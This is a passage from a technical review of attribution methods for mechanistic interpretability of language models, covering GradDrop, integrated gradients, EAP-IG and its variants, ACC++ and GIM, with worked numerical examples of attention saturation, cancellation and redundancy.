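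Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the passes from cancelling each other. For example, suppose a component in layer 1 of a four-layer model has an estimated direct effect of +1.00 and an estimated indirect effect of −1.50 through layer 3. Attribution patching gives −0.50. The passes that drop layers 2, 3 and 4 give −0.50, +1.00 and −0.50, which average to zero. Averaging with signs would thus create a new false negative, whereas the absolute values average to 0.67. However, GradDrop doesn't show whether the component raises or lowers the metric, so the sign has to come from verification.

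What counts as a layer depends on the model. Pythia computes a layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so the heads cannot affect the MLP in the same layer. In GPT-2 the MLP receives the heads' output, so a head can have an indirect effect through the MLP in its own layer. Dropping the whole layer removes both this path and the head's direct path, so it can't expose a cancellation between them. Treating attention and MLP as separate layers would solve this but double the number of passes.

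### An example at several depths

Suppose the neuron from the start of this section is in layer 1 of a four-layer model, and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 3. Its direct effect is +1.00 and its true indirect effect is −0.90, but attribution patching estimates the indirect effect as −0.99.

| Layer dropped | Paths that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | direct, through layer 3 | 0.01 |
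| 3 | direct | 1.00 |
| 4 | direct, through layer 3 | 0.01 |

The estimates add up to 1.02, and dividing by 3 gives 0.34. The true effect is 0.10 and attribution patching gives 0.01, so GradDrop replaces a large underestimate with an overestimate. The overestimate is better for anyone who verifies the top components.

In a model with 36 layers, as in Pythia-12B, only one pass still drops the responsible layer. It gives 1.00, while 34 passes give 0.01 and one gives zero. The total is 1.34, and dividing by 35 gives 0.038, which is below the true effect. More generally, if $D$ is the estimated direct effect and one later layer is responsible for the whole indirect effect, GradDrop gives

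$$\hat{c} = \frac{|D| + (L-2)\,|\hat{I}|}{L-1}.$$

| Layers in the model | Attribution patching | GradDrop | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.340 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.01 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.10 |

The exact answer at 12 layers is a coincidence. Averaging dilutes the one informative pass with all the others, so the correction weakens as models get deeper. It still helps at 36 layers, where it raises the neuron's estimate from 0.01 to 0.038, so the neuron would be verified sooner. Spreading the indirect effect evenly over several layers doesn't change the dilution, because more passes then each recover a smaller part of it.

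Taking the maximum over the passes instead of the average would avoid the dilution and give 1.00 at every depth. But it would also rank each component by its most favourable set of paths, no matter how much the rest of the network really offsets them. The resulting false positives could delay verification of the components that matter.

### Why it does not repair saturation

GradDrop removes terms from the sum over paths, but it can't enlarge a term that a saturated softmax has made tiny. In the earlier two-position example, the key can affect the metric only through its own head's softmax, whose slope at the clean score is 0.00247. Every backward pass multiplies the key's gradient by that slope, whichever later layer it drops. Queries and keys in saturated heads therefore still need the QK fix.

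The two failures can interact, though, because an error in the softmax may produce a cancellation that isn't real. Suppose a component in layer 1 of a four-layer model has a direct effect of +1.00, an effect of −1.00 through layer 2, and an effect of +0.50 through a saturated head in layer 3. Its true effect is 0.50. If saturation shrinks the estimate for the last path to 0.01, attribution patching gives 0.01 in total. GradDrop gives 0.34, because dropping layer 2 removes the −1.00 that cancels the direct effect. GradDrop doesn't correct the estimate for the path through the saturated head, but it ranks the component high enough to be worth checking.

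### Three requirements for the estimate

Kramár and colleagues list three requirements for GradDrop and argue informally that it should normally meet them. Their arguments depend on the model's depth and on how its layers interact.

GradDrop should not be much smaller than the ordinary estimate, because then it would create false negatives of its own. The argument is that most effects in a residual network are nearly independent of most layers. If only $|K|$ of the later layers matter to a component, dropping any of the others leaves its estimate unchanged, so

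$$\hat{c} \ge \frac{L - 1 - |K|}{L-1}\,|\hat{I}|.$$

If five layers matter, this guarantees at least 86% of the ordinary estimate in a 36-layer model but only 55% in a 12-layer model. A component whose only path runs through five layers in succession gets exactly these percentages, because dropping any one of them breaks the path. The argument is convincing for deep models but weaker for shallow ones, and it fails if a component depends on nearly every later layer.

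GradDrop also should not usually be much larger than the ordinary estimate, because false positives use up the budget for verification. No pass can give more than the sum of all the path estimates with their signs ignored. For GradDrop to reach $c$ times the ordinary estimate, that sum must therefore be at least

$$1 + \frac{(c-1)(L-1)}{|K|}$$

times the ordinary estimate. To triple the estimate in a 36-layer model with five layers that matter, the paths must add up to at least 15 times their net total. Kramár and colleagues' own formula gives 21, which is slightly too high because it leaves out the passes that return the ordinary estimate. They consider cancellation on this scale possible but generally unlikely.

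Even if such cancellation is rare, some of it will be real, and GradDrop gives the same result whether or not it is. If the indirect effect in the four-layer example really were −0.99, the ordinary estimate of 0.01 would be correct and GradDrop would still give 0.34. Kramár and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, because later components sometimes compensate for an earlier one that has been patched, and the patch effect then understates the earlier one's contribution. The pass that drops the compensating layer recovers some of that contribution. For someone who wants only the patch effect, however, the larger estimate is a false positive.

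The remaining requirement is that GradDrop should be significantly larger than the ordinary estimate when cancellation has made the latter too small. The argument compares each pass with the ordinary estimate. Let $\rho$ be the sum of the absolute differences, over the later layers that matter, divided by the absolute size of the total indirect estimate. If every indirect path runs through just one layer, $\rho$ is at least 1. The result is the bound

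$$\hat{c} \ge \frac{\rho\,|D| + (L - 1 - 2|K| - \rho)\,|\hat{I}|}{L-1}.$$

For the worked example, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound gives 0.333 with four layers and 0.0377 with 36, almost the same as the actual estimates. The bound therefore supports an increase, but its main term is the direct effect divided by $L - 1$. The increase shrinks with depth, from 34-fold in the four-layer model to less than fourfold in the 36-layer one.

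The argument also needs $\rho$ not to be small, which Kramár and colleagues call intuitively likely. Redundant layers could make it small. For example, two later layers might each remove 99% of a component's signal from the residual stream, according to their gradients. The first would reduce a direct effect of 1.00 to 0.01, and the second would reduce it to 0.0001. Dropping either layer gives only 0.01, because the other still removes 99%, and $\rho$ is about 0.02. If each layer actually removes only 70% under the full patch, the true effect is 0.09, but GradDrop in a 36-layer model gives about 0.0007. Exposing this cancellation would require dropping both layers in the same pass.

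Kramár and colleagues ultimately rely on their experiments for all three requirements. GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives in these experiments or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from the rescued neurons

To test whether cancellation caused the misses, Kramár and colleagues ran the Barcelona and Beijing prompts through Pythia-12B and divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total patch effect. This ratio is 10 in the worked example. A high ratio means that later layers offset most of the direct effect, or slightly more than all of it.

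The neurons that GradDrop rescued most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among all neurons with a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well, because a ratio of 5.35 means that later layers changed the metric in the opposite direction by between 81% and 119% of the direct effect, and a ratio of 12.2 means they did so by between 92% and 108%.

Later layers cancelling a direct effect can't explain the neuron with a ratio of 0, because it has no direct effect to cancel. Ratios of 0 are common. A neuron at any position before the last can influence the prediction only through later attention layers, and the median ratio over all neurons is also 0. Two indirect paths may have cancelled in this case, which GradDrop could also expose, but the direct-effect ratio can't confirm that. A better test would be to find the dropped layer that raised the estimate most,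 then run activation patching with that layer's contribution held at its clean value. If the neuron's effect becomes much larger, the layer was offsetting it.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from two neurons on one pair of prompts. The ratios were computed from exact effects, so they show that cancellation occurred but not that it caused the error in the estimate. For attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from the QK fix.

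Zhang and colleagues later found little benefit from GradDrop. They ranked the MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B with and without it, then measured the top-ranked neurons exactly. On three tasks, GradDrop lowered the remaining error by at most 0.011 percentage points, from 0.909% to 0.898%. It also added 0.85 to 1.4 seconds per layer to the 1.3 to 2.6 seconds needed without it.

This test measures the total error over all 14,336 neurons in a layer, so correcting the estimates for a few neurons could hardly change it. Verification with the ordinary ranking also found nearly all of the ten largest effects, which left few large misses for GradDrop to correct. With 42 layers, the model is deep enough for dilution to be severe. The result suggests that GradDrop is a poor way to reduce average error, but it is weaker evidence about how well GradDrop recovers rare, large false negatives.

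Zhang and Wang implemented something else under the name GradDrop, so their results for AtP* provide no evidence about the original method. They describe their version as suppressing the gradient from components whose "activation region changes under perturbation", and they list AtP* as needing the same compute as attribution patching. The original GradDrop drops each layer in turn, which would take 24 extra backward passes in Pythia-410M, the model they used for the comparison.

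### Cost, edges and many prompts

GradDrop adds $L$ backward passes for each prompt pair, but reusing intermediate results reduces the work to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ passes, or 18.5 for a model with 36 layers. A backward pass starts at the last layer, so dropping layer $\ell$ changes nothing until the pass reaches that layer. The program can therefore run one ordinary backward pass, store the gradient of the residual stream after each layer, and start each modified pass from the stored gradient at layer $\ell$. The modified passes then cover about half the model on average.

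Combining GradDrop with the QK fix requires little extra computation. The changes in attention weights depend only on the two forward passes, so the program computes them once and multiplies them by the gradient with respect to those weights from each backward pass.

Some components can be checked with less compute. Kramár and colleagues point out that direct effects are easy to compute for every component without attribution patching. A component with a large direct effect and a tiny estimated total effect is an obvious candidate for verification. This check misses cancellation between indirect paths, and it can't find anything at positions before the last.

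For most types of edge, GradDrop multiplies the computation by $(L+1)/2$, because each pair of components needs a separate dot product for each distinct gradient at the later component. Edges into single neurons are an exception because the gradient there is a single number, so the program can average its absolute values once and use the result for every incoming edge.

GradDrop combined with the QK fix requires the most compute for edges into a query or key. According to Kramár and colleagues' formulas for Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, adding GradDrop raises the fix's compute multiplier from 10.5 to about 85 on a 20-token prompt and from 96 to about 344 on a 1,024-token prompt.

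The paper's recommended method for edges omits GradDrop because GradDrop requires extra computation and because edge scores already separate many of the paths that cancel. In the worked example, the neuron's edge to the output would score +1.00 and its edge to layer 3 would score −0.99. Both would rank high even though their sum is close to zero.

This reasoning applies to the edges that leave the neuron but not to those that enter it. An incoming edge's score uses the neuron's total gradient, in which the two paths have already cancelled. Ranking edges by absolute score, as Syed and colleagues do, could therefore keep the neuron's outgoing edges but discard the incoming ones, which show where its information comes from. If a neuron's outgoing edges have large scores of opposite sign, it is worth checking its incoming edges by exact patching.

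GradDrop also helps less when the experimenter averages over many prompt pairs. Two effects must match closely to cancel almost completely, and Kramár and colleagues found that such cancellation tends to depend on the prompts. Suppose a component's true effect is 0.30 on each of ten pairs, and cancellation reduces the estimate to 0.01 on one of them. If the other nine estimates are accurate, the average is 0.271, which is close enough for ranking. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs but not for larger sets. Averaging wouldn't remove a cancellation that recurs on every prompt, as when a later layer always erases what the component writes.

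## Integrating gradients along a path instead

The QK fix and GradDrop both use gradients at the clean activations. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradients at several points between the clean and noise activations. A saturated head has almost no gradient at the clean end, but if the patch moves its attention, the gradient must be large somewhere between the two. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced IG in 2017 to find which features of an input, such as the pixels of an image, determine a network's output. Researchers now also apply it to components inside language models.

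### The average gradient along a path

As before, let $g(t) = m(a + t\delta)$ be the metric when a component has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its clean activation to its noise activation. The total change in $g$ is the integral of its slope:

$$g(1) - g(0) = \int_0^1 g'(t)\,dt = \delta^{\top} \int_0^1 \nabla m(a + t\delta)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is IG, the change in activation multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line. Attribution patching uses the same expression but takes the gradient only at $t = 0$. The left-hand side is the patch effect, so IG with an exact integral equals the patch effect, however nonlinear the metric is.

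IG also divides the effect among the coordinates of the activation. Coordinate $i$ gets its change, $\delta_i$, times the metric's average derivative with respect to that coordinate along the path. These shares add up to the total change in the metric, a property called completeness.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over $S$ points. The midpoint rule divides the path into $S$ equal steps and takes the gradient in the middle of each:

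$$\hat{I}^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \delta^{\top}\, \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla m\!\left(a + \frac{k - 1/2}{S}\,\delta\right).$$

In the two-position example, where the relative score falls from 6 to −2, the midpoints of five equal steps are 5.2, 3.6, 2.0, 0.4 and −1.2. The slopes there are 0.005, 0.026, 0.105, 0.240 and 0.178, and their average is 0.111. Multiplying the average by the change of −8 gives an estimated effect of −0.887. The true effect is −0.878, and attribution patching gave −0.0197.

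The placement of the points matters when there are only a few. EAP-IG, the best-known version of IG for language models, takes the gradient at whichever end of each step is nearer the clean prompt, so its points include the clean activation but not the noise activation.

| Steps | Midpoint of each step | Clean end of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.840 | −0.020 |
| 2 | −1.071 | −0.430 |
| 5 | −0.887 | −0.779 |
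| 10 | −0.881 | −0.833 |

The two-step result shows that the one-step midpoint result is close by luck. Going from five steps to ten cuts the midpoint error to a quarter and the other error to about half. This is the usual pattern for smooth functions, so midpoints are the better choice when each step requires running the model.

More extreme saturation needs more steps. Suppose the relative score falls from 36 to −24. Attention changes almost entirely between scores of 5 and −5, which is a sixth of the path. With five steps, the midpoints are 30, 18, 6, −6 and −18. They all miss this stretch, so the estimated effect is −0.059, while the true effect is −1.000. Ten steps give −0.544 and twenty give −0.964. A simple way to detect this problem is to double the number of steps and compare the results.

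### Moving one component at a time

The calculation above is single-component IG, in which one component moves along its path while the others respond only as they would to a patch. It converges to the exact patch effect even with saturation, cancellation or a curved metric. But each point on the path needs a forward and a backward pass, and each component has its own path. Activation patching computes the same effect with one forward pass per component, because the effect depends only on the metric at the two ends of the path.

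For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt for ten-step IG. Patching every head would give the exact answer in 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang treat single-component IG as an accuracy ceiling for approximations, but it takes more compute than exact patching.

In their measurements on one task in Pythia-410M, the error on the five most important heads was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35, although completeness implies that it should approach zero as the number of steps grows. Either the metric changes too abruptly along the path for 35 steps to capture, or their IG calculation and their patching experiment differ in some other way.

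Agreement between single-component IG and exact interventions therefore tests the code more than it provides evidence about a model. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five small transformers to match brackets, then predicted how the loss would change when he replaced each component's activation with its average. The correlation between predicted and measured changes ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 with attribution patching, and was above 0.9995 with 32-step IG. In Pythia-70M, the correlation over six layers was 0.05 with attribution patching and 0.98 with IG. McCann calls the agreement on the bracket models tautological because completeness guarantees it.

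McCann's comparison shows how badly attribution patching can fail, but he attributes the failure to a loss near its minimum, where the gradient is small and noisy. This is a problem with a flat metric, separate from saturated attention. He recommends IG as the default predictor for checking patch effects on trained models, but running the interventions directly would be exact and faster.

Single-component IG is still useful for dividing a large component's effect. Patching a whole MLP layer measures only the layer's total effect. Single-component IG moves the layer's output along a path and assigns each neuron a share of that effect, using a few passes for the whole layer. These shares aren't the effects of patching each neuron separately, because all the neurons move together.

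### Moving everything together

Joint IG moves the input, or many components together, along a path. Each point still needs one forward pass and one backward pass, but the same two passes give attributions for every component. Five steps therefore take roughly five times as long as attribution patching, regardless of the number of components.

The saving changes what the scores measure. Suppose two components, $x$ and $y$, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the noise prompt. The metric could be $xy$ if the behaviour needs both, or $x + y - xy$ if either is enough.

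| Metric | Effect of patching either one | Attribution patching | Joint IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: $xy$ | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Either enough: $x + y - xy$ | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Attribution patching is exact here because the metric is linear in each component when the other stays fixed. When both components are necessary, joint IG gives each only half its patching effect, because $y$ falls along the path on which the gradients for $x$ are computed. When either component is enough, joint IG gives each a score of −0.5, although patching either one alone does nothing.

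In both cases the joint scores add up to −1, the change in the metric when both components take their noise values. Joint IG divides this total change among the components, while the patch effect measures the result of changing one component alone. The either-enough scores can help someone find backup components. The both-needed scores are a risk for verification, and the risk grows with the number of components. If ten components are all necessary in this way, each receives a tenth of its patch effect.

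Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced the most widely used form of joint IG, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the clean and noise embeddings, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ the outputs of component $u$ on the two prompts, and $x_v$ the input of a later component $v$. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

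$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\,e' + \frac{k}{S}(e - e')}.$$

With $S = 1$, the only gradient comes from the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to attribution patching for edges. The gradient of the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero on the clean run, but EAP-IG still works with this divergence because it also takes gradients on the blended prompts.

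EAP-IG also differs from a true path integral because it ignores how far a component moves on each step. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the components inside the model do not. In the earlier example of a head with two positions, suppose that blending the prompts lowers its relative score steadily from 6 to −2, that the component is the attention weight $\alpha_1$, and that the metric is its square. The average weight along the path is 0.734, so the average slope of the metric is 1.469. Multiplying this slope by the change in weight, −0.878, gives an estimated effect of −1.290, but the true effect is −0.981.

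More steps can't remove this error, because the weight stays near 1 for much of the path and the average counts the gradients there too heavily. Multiplying each gradient by the component's movement on that step would give −0.981 in this example. The program would have to store the activations at every step, but it would need no extra passes. When several components move, the result would still include interactions between them.

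EAP-IG's edge scores don't in general satisfy completeness, although *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, states that EAP-IG does. The original IG satisfies it for the input embeddings. The edge scores don't because the paths are curved and because an effect that passes through several edges in a row is counted once at each of them. Their sum therefore can't be used to check the calculation.

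### Several methods under one name

Papers disagree about what EAP-IG interpolates. *Beyond Patching* (2026) interpolates the input embeddings, as Hanna and colleagues did. *MINAR* (2026), which looks for circuits in graph neural networks, gives a path between the two values at the start of an edge. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) both describe a path between inputs but write the formula in terms of an edge's activation. Zhang and Wang describe EAP-IG as interpolating all the activations at once.

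These versions differ in cost and can give different scores. Hanna and colleagues compared several of them:

- Marks and colleagues moved the activations in one part of a layer at a time, such as all its attention heads. This avoids blended inputs, but each part needs its own set of passes, so the cost grows with the model's depth. It worked about as well as blending the embeddings.
- The AutoCircuit software moved all the activations in the same run. Its circuits were worse than those from blended embeddings on five of six tasks.
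- A simpler method, which Nanda suggested, averaged the gradients from the clean and noise prompts without any points in between. Blended embeddings did better on only one of the six tasks.

The success of Nanda's two-gradient method suggests that many missed edges have a useful gradient on at least one of the two prompts. The method fails when a head is saturated on both. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one position on the clean prompt and almost entirely to another on the noise prompt, so that the relative score falls from 6 to −6. The slope is 0.00247 on both prompts, so the two-gradient estimate is −0.030, while the true effect is −0.995. Integrated gradients with five midpoints gives −1.005.

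### What the 2024 experiments found

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG mainly by measuring how faithful its circuits are. A circuit is a subset of a model's edges, and it is faithful if the model still performs the task when all other edges carry their noise activations. They scored the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on six tasks with attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching, and built a circuit from each set of scores.

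With the same metric, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from attribution patching on every task. The differences were largest for subject–verb agreement and for naming the category that a word belongs to. For subject–verb agreement, attribution patching gave a low score to a necessary edge, the one from the embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected therefore had no connection to the input, and removing such heads left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG also did at least as well as attribution patching in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

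Five steps were enough in tests of 2 to 50 steps on three tasks, where every setting above two gave similar results. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended 20 to 300 steps for the original IG. Hanna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference: two similar prompts may be closer together than an image and a blank baseline, and finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral.

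Their comparison with exact patch effects supports the second explanation. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact scores on every task, always higher than attribution patching's. But its average error was only slightly smaller, and not on every task. Over all edges, its ranking matched the exact ranking less closely than attribution patching's did. EAP-IG had the advantage mainly among roughly the top 50 edges. These results therefore give some reason to prefer EAP-IG when verifying only a short list of edges, but they don't show that it would leave fewer false negatives further down the ranking.

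Faithfulness is also an imperfect measure of how well a method estimates patch effects. On the word-category task, EAP-IG with the Kullback–Leibler divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits built from exact scores were not fully faithful. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have done so well because it missed important heads that work against the correct answer.

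### A path that follows the model

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path wastes steps on flat regions. For one edge in GPT-2, they found the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, starts from the clean activations and chooses each step by gradient descent, moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the noise prompt.

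Flat regions correctly contribute zero to the integral, because the metric doesn't change there. They still matter because a method with only five steps may place few of them in the region where the metric does change, and because EAP-IG's average doesn't account for how far each component moves.

EAP-GP doesn't restore the exact integral either. It multiplies the average gradient along its curved path by the overall change in activation, and this product generally differs from the integral along that path. Each step also has a fixed length of one, so the path may not reach the noise activation. If the activation in the two-position example is the relative score, five steps reach 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, stopping short of −2. The resulting estimate is −0.594, which is further from the true −0.878 than the estimate from five-step IG on a straight path. But a path in one dimension can't go around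 a flat region, so EAP-GP could do better in a real model.

EAP-GP found more faithful circuits in GPT-2 Small than EAP-IG or attribution patching. With 97.5% of the edges removed, its circuit for identifying who receives an object recovered 80.1% of the model's performance, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for attribution patching. On a task about choosing a later year, the figures were 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. *CircuitKIT* reports a ratio of about two, so some of the difference probably comes from the implementation. The faithfulness tests measured whole circuits and did not compare individual scores with patch effects, so they can't show whether EAP-GP finds saturated keys that EAP-IG misses.

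### How stable the scores are

The choice of path can change which circuit a researcher finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) compared several versions of EAP-IG in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. It measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in either. On the later-year task, the circuit from blended inputs had an overlap of 0.571 with a reference circuit, while the circuit from interpolated activations had an overlap of 0.098, but both disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts.

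The circuits had only 16 and 17 edges, so a few changes could lower the overlap considerably. Still, because the two circuits performed equally well with so little overlap, a researcher can't tell from performance alone which version found the right components.

Resampling the prompts also changed the circuits. When Méloux and colleagues drew new samples from the same dataset, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across their models and tasks. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

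Some of this variation is real, because an edge's exact effect also varies across prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of attribution patching's estimates often exceeded the mean. Better estimates could therefore remove only part of the instability, and averaging over more prompts would still be necessary.

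Changing the attribution rule has a large effect too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with RelP, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. Across five models and six tasks, the average rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.36. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. Given this disagreement, a published EAP-IG circuit needs verification before anyone treats its components as the ones responsible, although we can't tell which method is more accurate without exact patch effects for comparison.

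In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) provide a good example of such a check. They added a vector to a model's activations to make it refuse requests or stop refusing them. To find the edges that carried the effect, they used ten-step EAP-IG, increasing the vector's strength from zero to full along the path. Almost none of the top edges led to queries or keys.

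Saturated attention could have produced the same result by lowering the EAP-IG scores of the query and key edges. But Cheng and colleagues also held every attention score at its unsteered value, and the steering lost only 8.83% of its effect. This intervention confirms that queries and keys mattered little for this behaviour, which the EAP-IG scores alone could not establish.

### Integrating through the softmax alone

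The QK fix is itself a path integral. Let $s(t)$ be the scores at one reading position as a patched query or key moves from its clean to its noise value, and let $\Delta s$ be the total change in those scores. Let $J(t)$ be the matrix of softmax derivatives at $s(t)$, and $b(t)$ the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weights at that point. The three estimates are then

$$\begin{aligned}
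\text{attribution patching:} \quad & b(0)^{\top} J(0)\, \Delta s, \\
\text{QK fix:} \quad & b(0)^{\top} \int_0^1 J(t)\, \Delta s\, dt = b(0)^{\top} (\alpha' - \alpha), \\
\text{single-component IG:} \quad & \int_0^1 b(t)^{\top} J(t)\, \Delta s\, dt.
\end{aligned}$$

For a key, each estimate is a sum over the positions that attend to it. The QK fix integrates the softmax but holds the gradient through the rest of the model at its clean value. The integral of the softmax's derivative is the difference between the new and old attention weights, so the fix needs no integration steps and the shape of the path doesn't matter. Single-component IG also updates the gradient through the rest of the model, so it has to run that part of the model at each point on the path.

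Whether updating the later gradient matters depends on what follows the attention weights. The two-position example shows this with three metrics, using five midpoints for IG:

| Metric | Patch effect | Attribution patching | QK fix | Single-component IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.878 | −0.887 |
| $\alpha_1^2$ | −0.981 | −0.039 | −1.752 | −0.986 |
| $\sigma(12\alpha_1 - 6)$ | −0.987 | −0.0006 | −0.027 | −0.976 |

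As before, the QK fix is exact when the metric is the weight itself. When the metric is the squared weight, the slope at the clean value is $2\alpha_1 = 1.995$. The correct multiplier is the average slope over the change, $\alpha_1 + \alpha'_1 = 1.117$, so the fix overestimates the effect by 79%. Verification would still find this key early. The underestimate for the last metric, the second sigmoid from the earlier example, is more serious. Five-step IG estimates the effect well for all three metrics, but in a real model it would need five forward and backward passes for this one key.

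Integrating through the softmax can also divide the QK fix's estimate among earlier components. If several components contribute to the change in a key, and layer normalisation keeps its clean scale, each contributes a known part of $\Delta s$. Replacing $\Delta s$ in the fix's integral with one of these parts gives that component's share, and the shares add up to the fix's estimate for the key. Because the softmax is not linear, the effects of patching the contributions one at a time would not generally add up to that estimate.

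Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use a similar division to explain why a head attends to a particular position. Their method, ACC++, needs only one forward pass on one prompt:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, one of which attends to the other.
2. Split the residual stream at one of those positions into the contributions of earlier components. Then split each contribution along the directions that the head uses to compute its scores. Franco and colleagues call the resulting pieces candidate signals.
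3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the head's scores. These amounts add up exactly to the full scores.
4. Use IG on the softmax to estimate how much each candidate contributes to the chosen attention weight.
5. Remove the highest-ranked candidates one at a time, recomputing the softmax after each, until the weight falls below a threshold.

Each point in step 4 requires only the softmax and its derivative for one row of scores, so even 64 points would take little compute and no further runs of the model. The path changes all the candidates at once, so each candidate's IG score includes interactions with the others, but step 5 tests the removals with the exact softmax.

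IG can change the ranking of candidates only if the head attends over at least three positions. With two, saturation shrinks every candidate's gradient by the same factor, so the order stays the same. When there are more, the clean gradient mainly reflects the difference between the most-attended position and the runner-up, while averaging gradients along a path can give the other positions more weight.

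ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than its predecessor, which used a linear approximation to attention. On the task of identifying who receives an object, the average number of edges fell from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also defines candidate signals more narrowly, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to integrated gradients.

ACC++ scores also measure something different from activation patching. They identify what makes a head attend to a position, whereas a patch effect also depends on how that attention changes the output. A signal can be essential to a head's attention and still have a small patch effect if the head copies much the same information from wherever it attends. However, ACC++ does trace its circuits back from components that directly affect the answer, and removing some of the signals it found often changed the model's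 performance.

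## When several positions carry the same information: changed gradient rules for attention

If a head reads the same information from two positions, removing either one barely changes its output, because the softmax moves the lost weight to the other position. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *GIM*. In this case the gradient is nearly zero even though no single position holds all the attention. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass to give such positions more credit.

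### A head with a spare copy

In their example, the attention weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), so the head's output is 1. Removing the first position from the softmax changes the weights to (0, 1, 0), and removing only the second changes them to (1, 0, 0). The output is still 1 in both cases. Removing both positions leaves all the attention on the third, and the output falls to 0.

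Activation patching on either key alone therefore gives an effect of zero. The QK fix and single-component IG also give zero, because both match the patch effect when the metric is the head's output.

We can compare the methods on a version with finite scores. Suppose the clean scores are (4, 4, 0), which give weights of about (0.495, 0.495, 0.009), and a noise key lowers the score at its position from 4 to −4.

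| Scores | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.991 | |
| (−4, 4, 0) | 0.982 | −0.009 |
| (4, −4, 0) | 0.982 | −0.009 |
| (−4, −4, 0) | 0.035 | −0.956 |

The joint effect is about 54 times the sum of the two separate effects.

AtP\* accounts for the softmax's normalisation, because the formulas that Kramár and colleagues give subtract the clean attention weights from fully recomputed ones. In the example, the first weight falls by 0.495, the second rises by 0.486 and the third rises by 0.009. Multiplying these changes by the values gives −0.009, the true effect. An earlier version of the GIM paper wrongly states that AtP\* ignores normalisation. A formula that did so would count only the first weight's fall and give −0.495. Edin and colleagues implemented only the softmax part of AtP\* for their comparisons, and if their code followed their description, they tested a different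 method from the one Kramár and colleagues define.

### Whether a score near zero is an error

The answer depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Edin and colleagues use the analogy of a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either bullet would kill him, stopping one soldier doesn't save him. Someone who tested the soldiers one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they caused the death.

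The argument for a score near zero is that the softmax's compensation is part of the model's real response to a patch. Anyone who plans to edit one key, or to verify keys one at a time, needs to measure the effect with that compensation included. For that purpose, a large score for either key would be a false positive.

The argument for a larger score is that components often change together, as they do in faithfulness tests of circuits. If the circuit omits both keys because each scored near zero, the head loses both copies and the behaviour breaks. An earlier component can also affect both keys, so patching it changes both scores.

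A flat gradient can be wrong even when the target is an ordinary patch effect. For example, if a noise query lowers both scores to −4, the true effect of patching the query is −0.956. The QK fix gives exactly this number, but attribution patching gives −0.072, which makes the query a false negative. The flat gradient does no harm when ranking either key, because each key's true effect is tiny.

Edin and colleagues accept that the right target depends on the causal question. In the newer, retitled version of their paper, they say that an estimate should reflect the joint effect only if the patch would change several interacting scores. This is hard to determine for a component in an early layer because the number of paths to later heads grows exponentially with depth. GIM rests on the assumption that every patch changes all the interacting scores, which they acknowledge can be false.

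Other methods can find redundant keys without changing the gradient rule. Patching both keys together measures their joint effect directly. Patching in the other direction also works. Starting from the noise scores (−4, −4, 0), restoring either key alone raises the output from 0.035 to 0.982. Joint IG gives each key half the joint effect, or −0.478.

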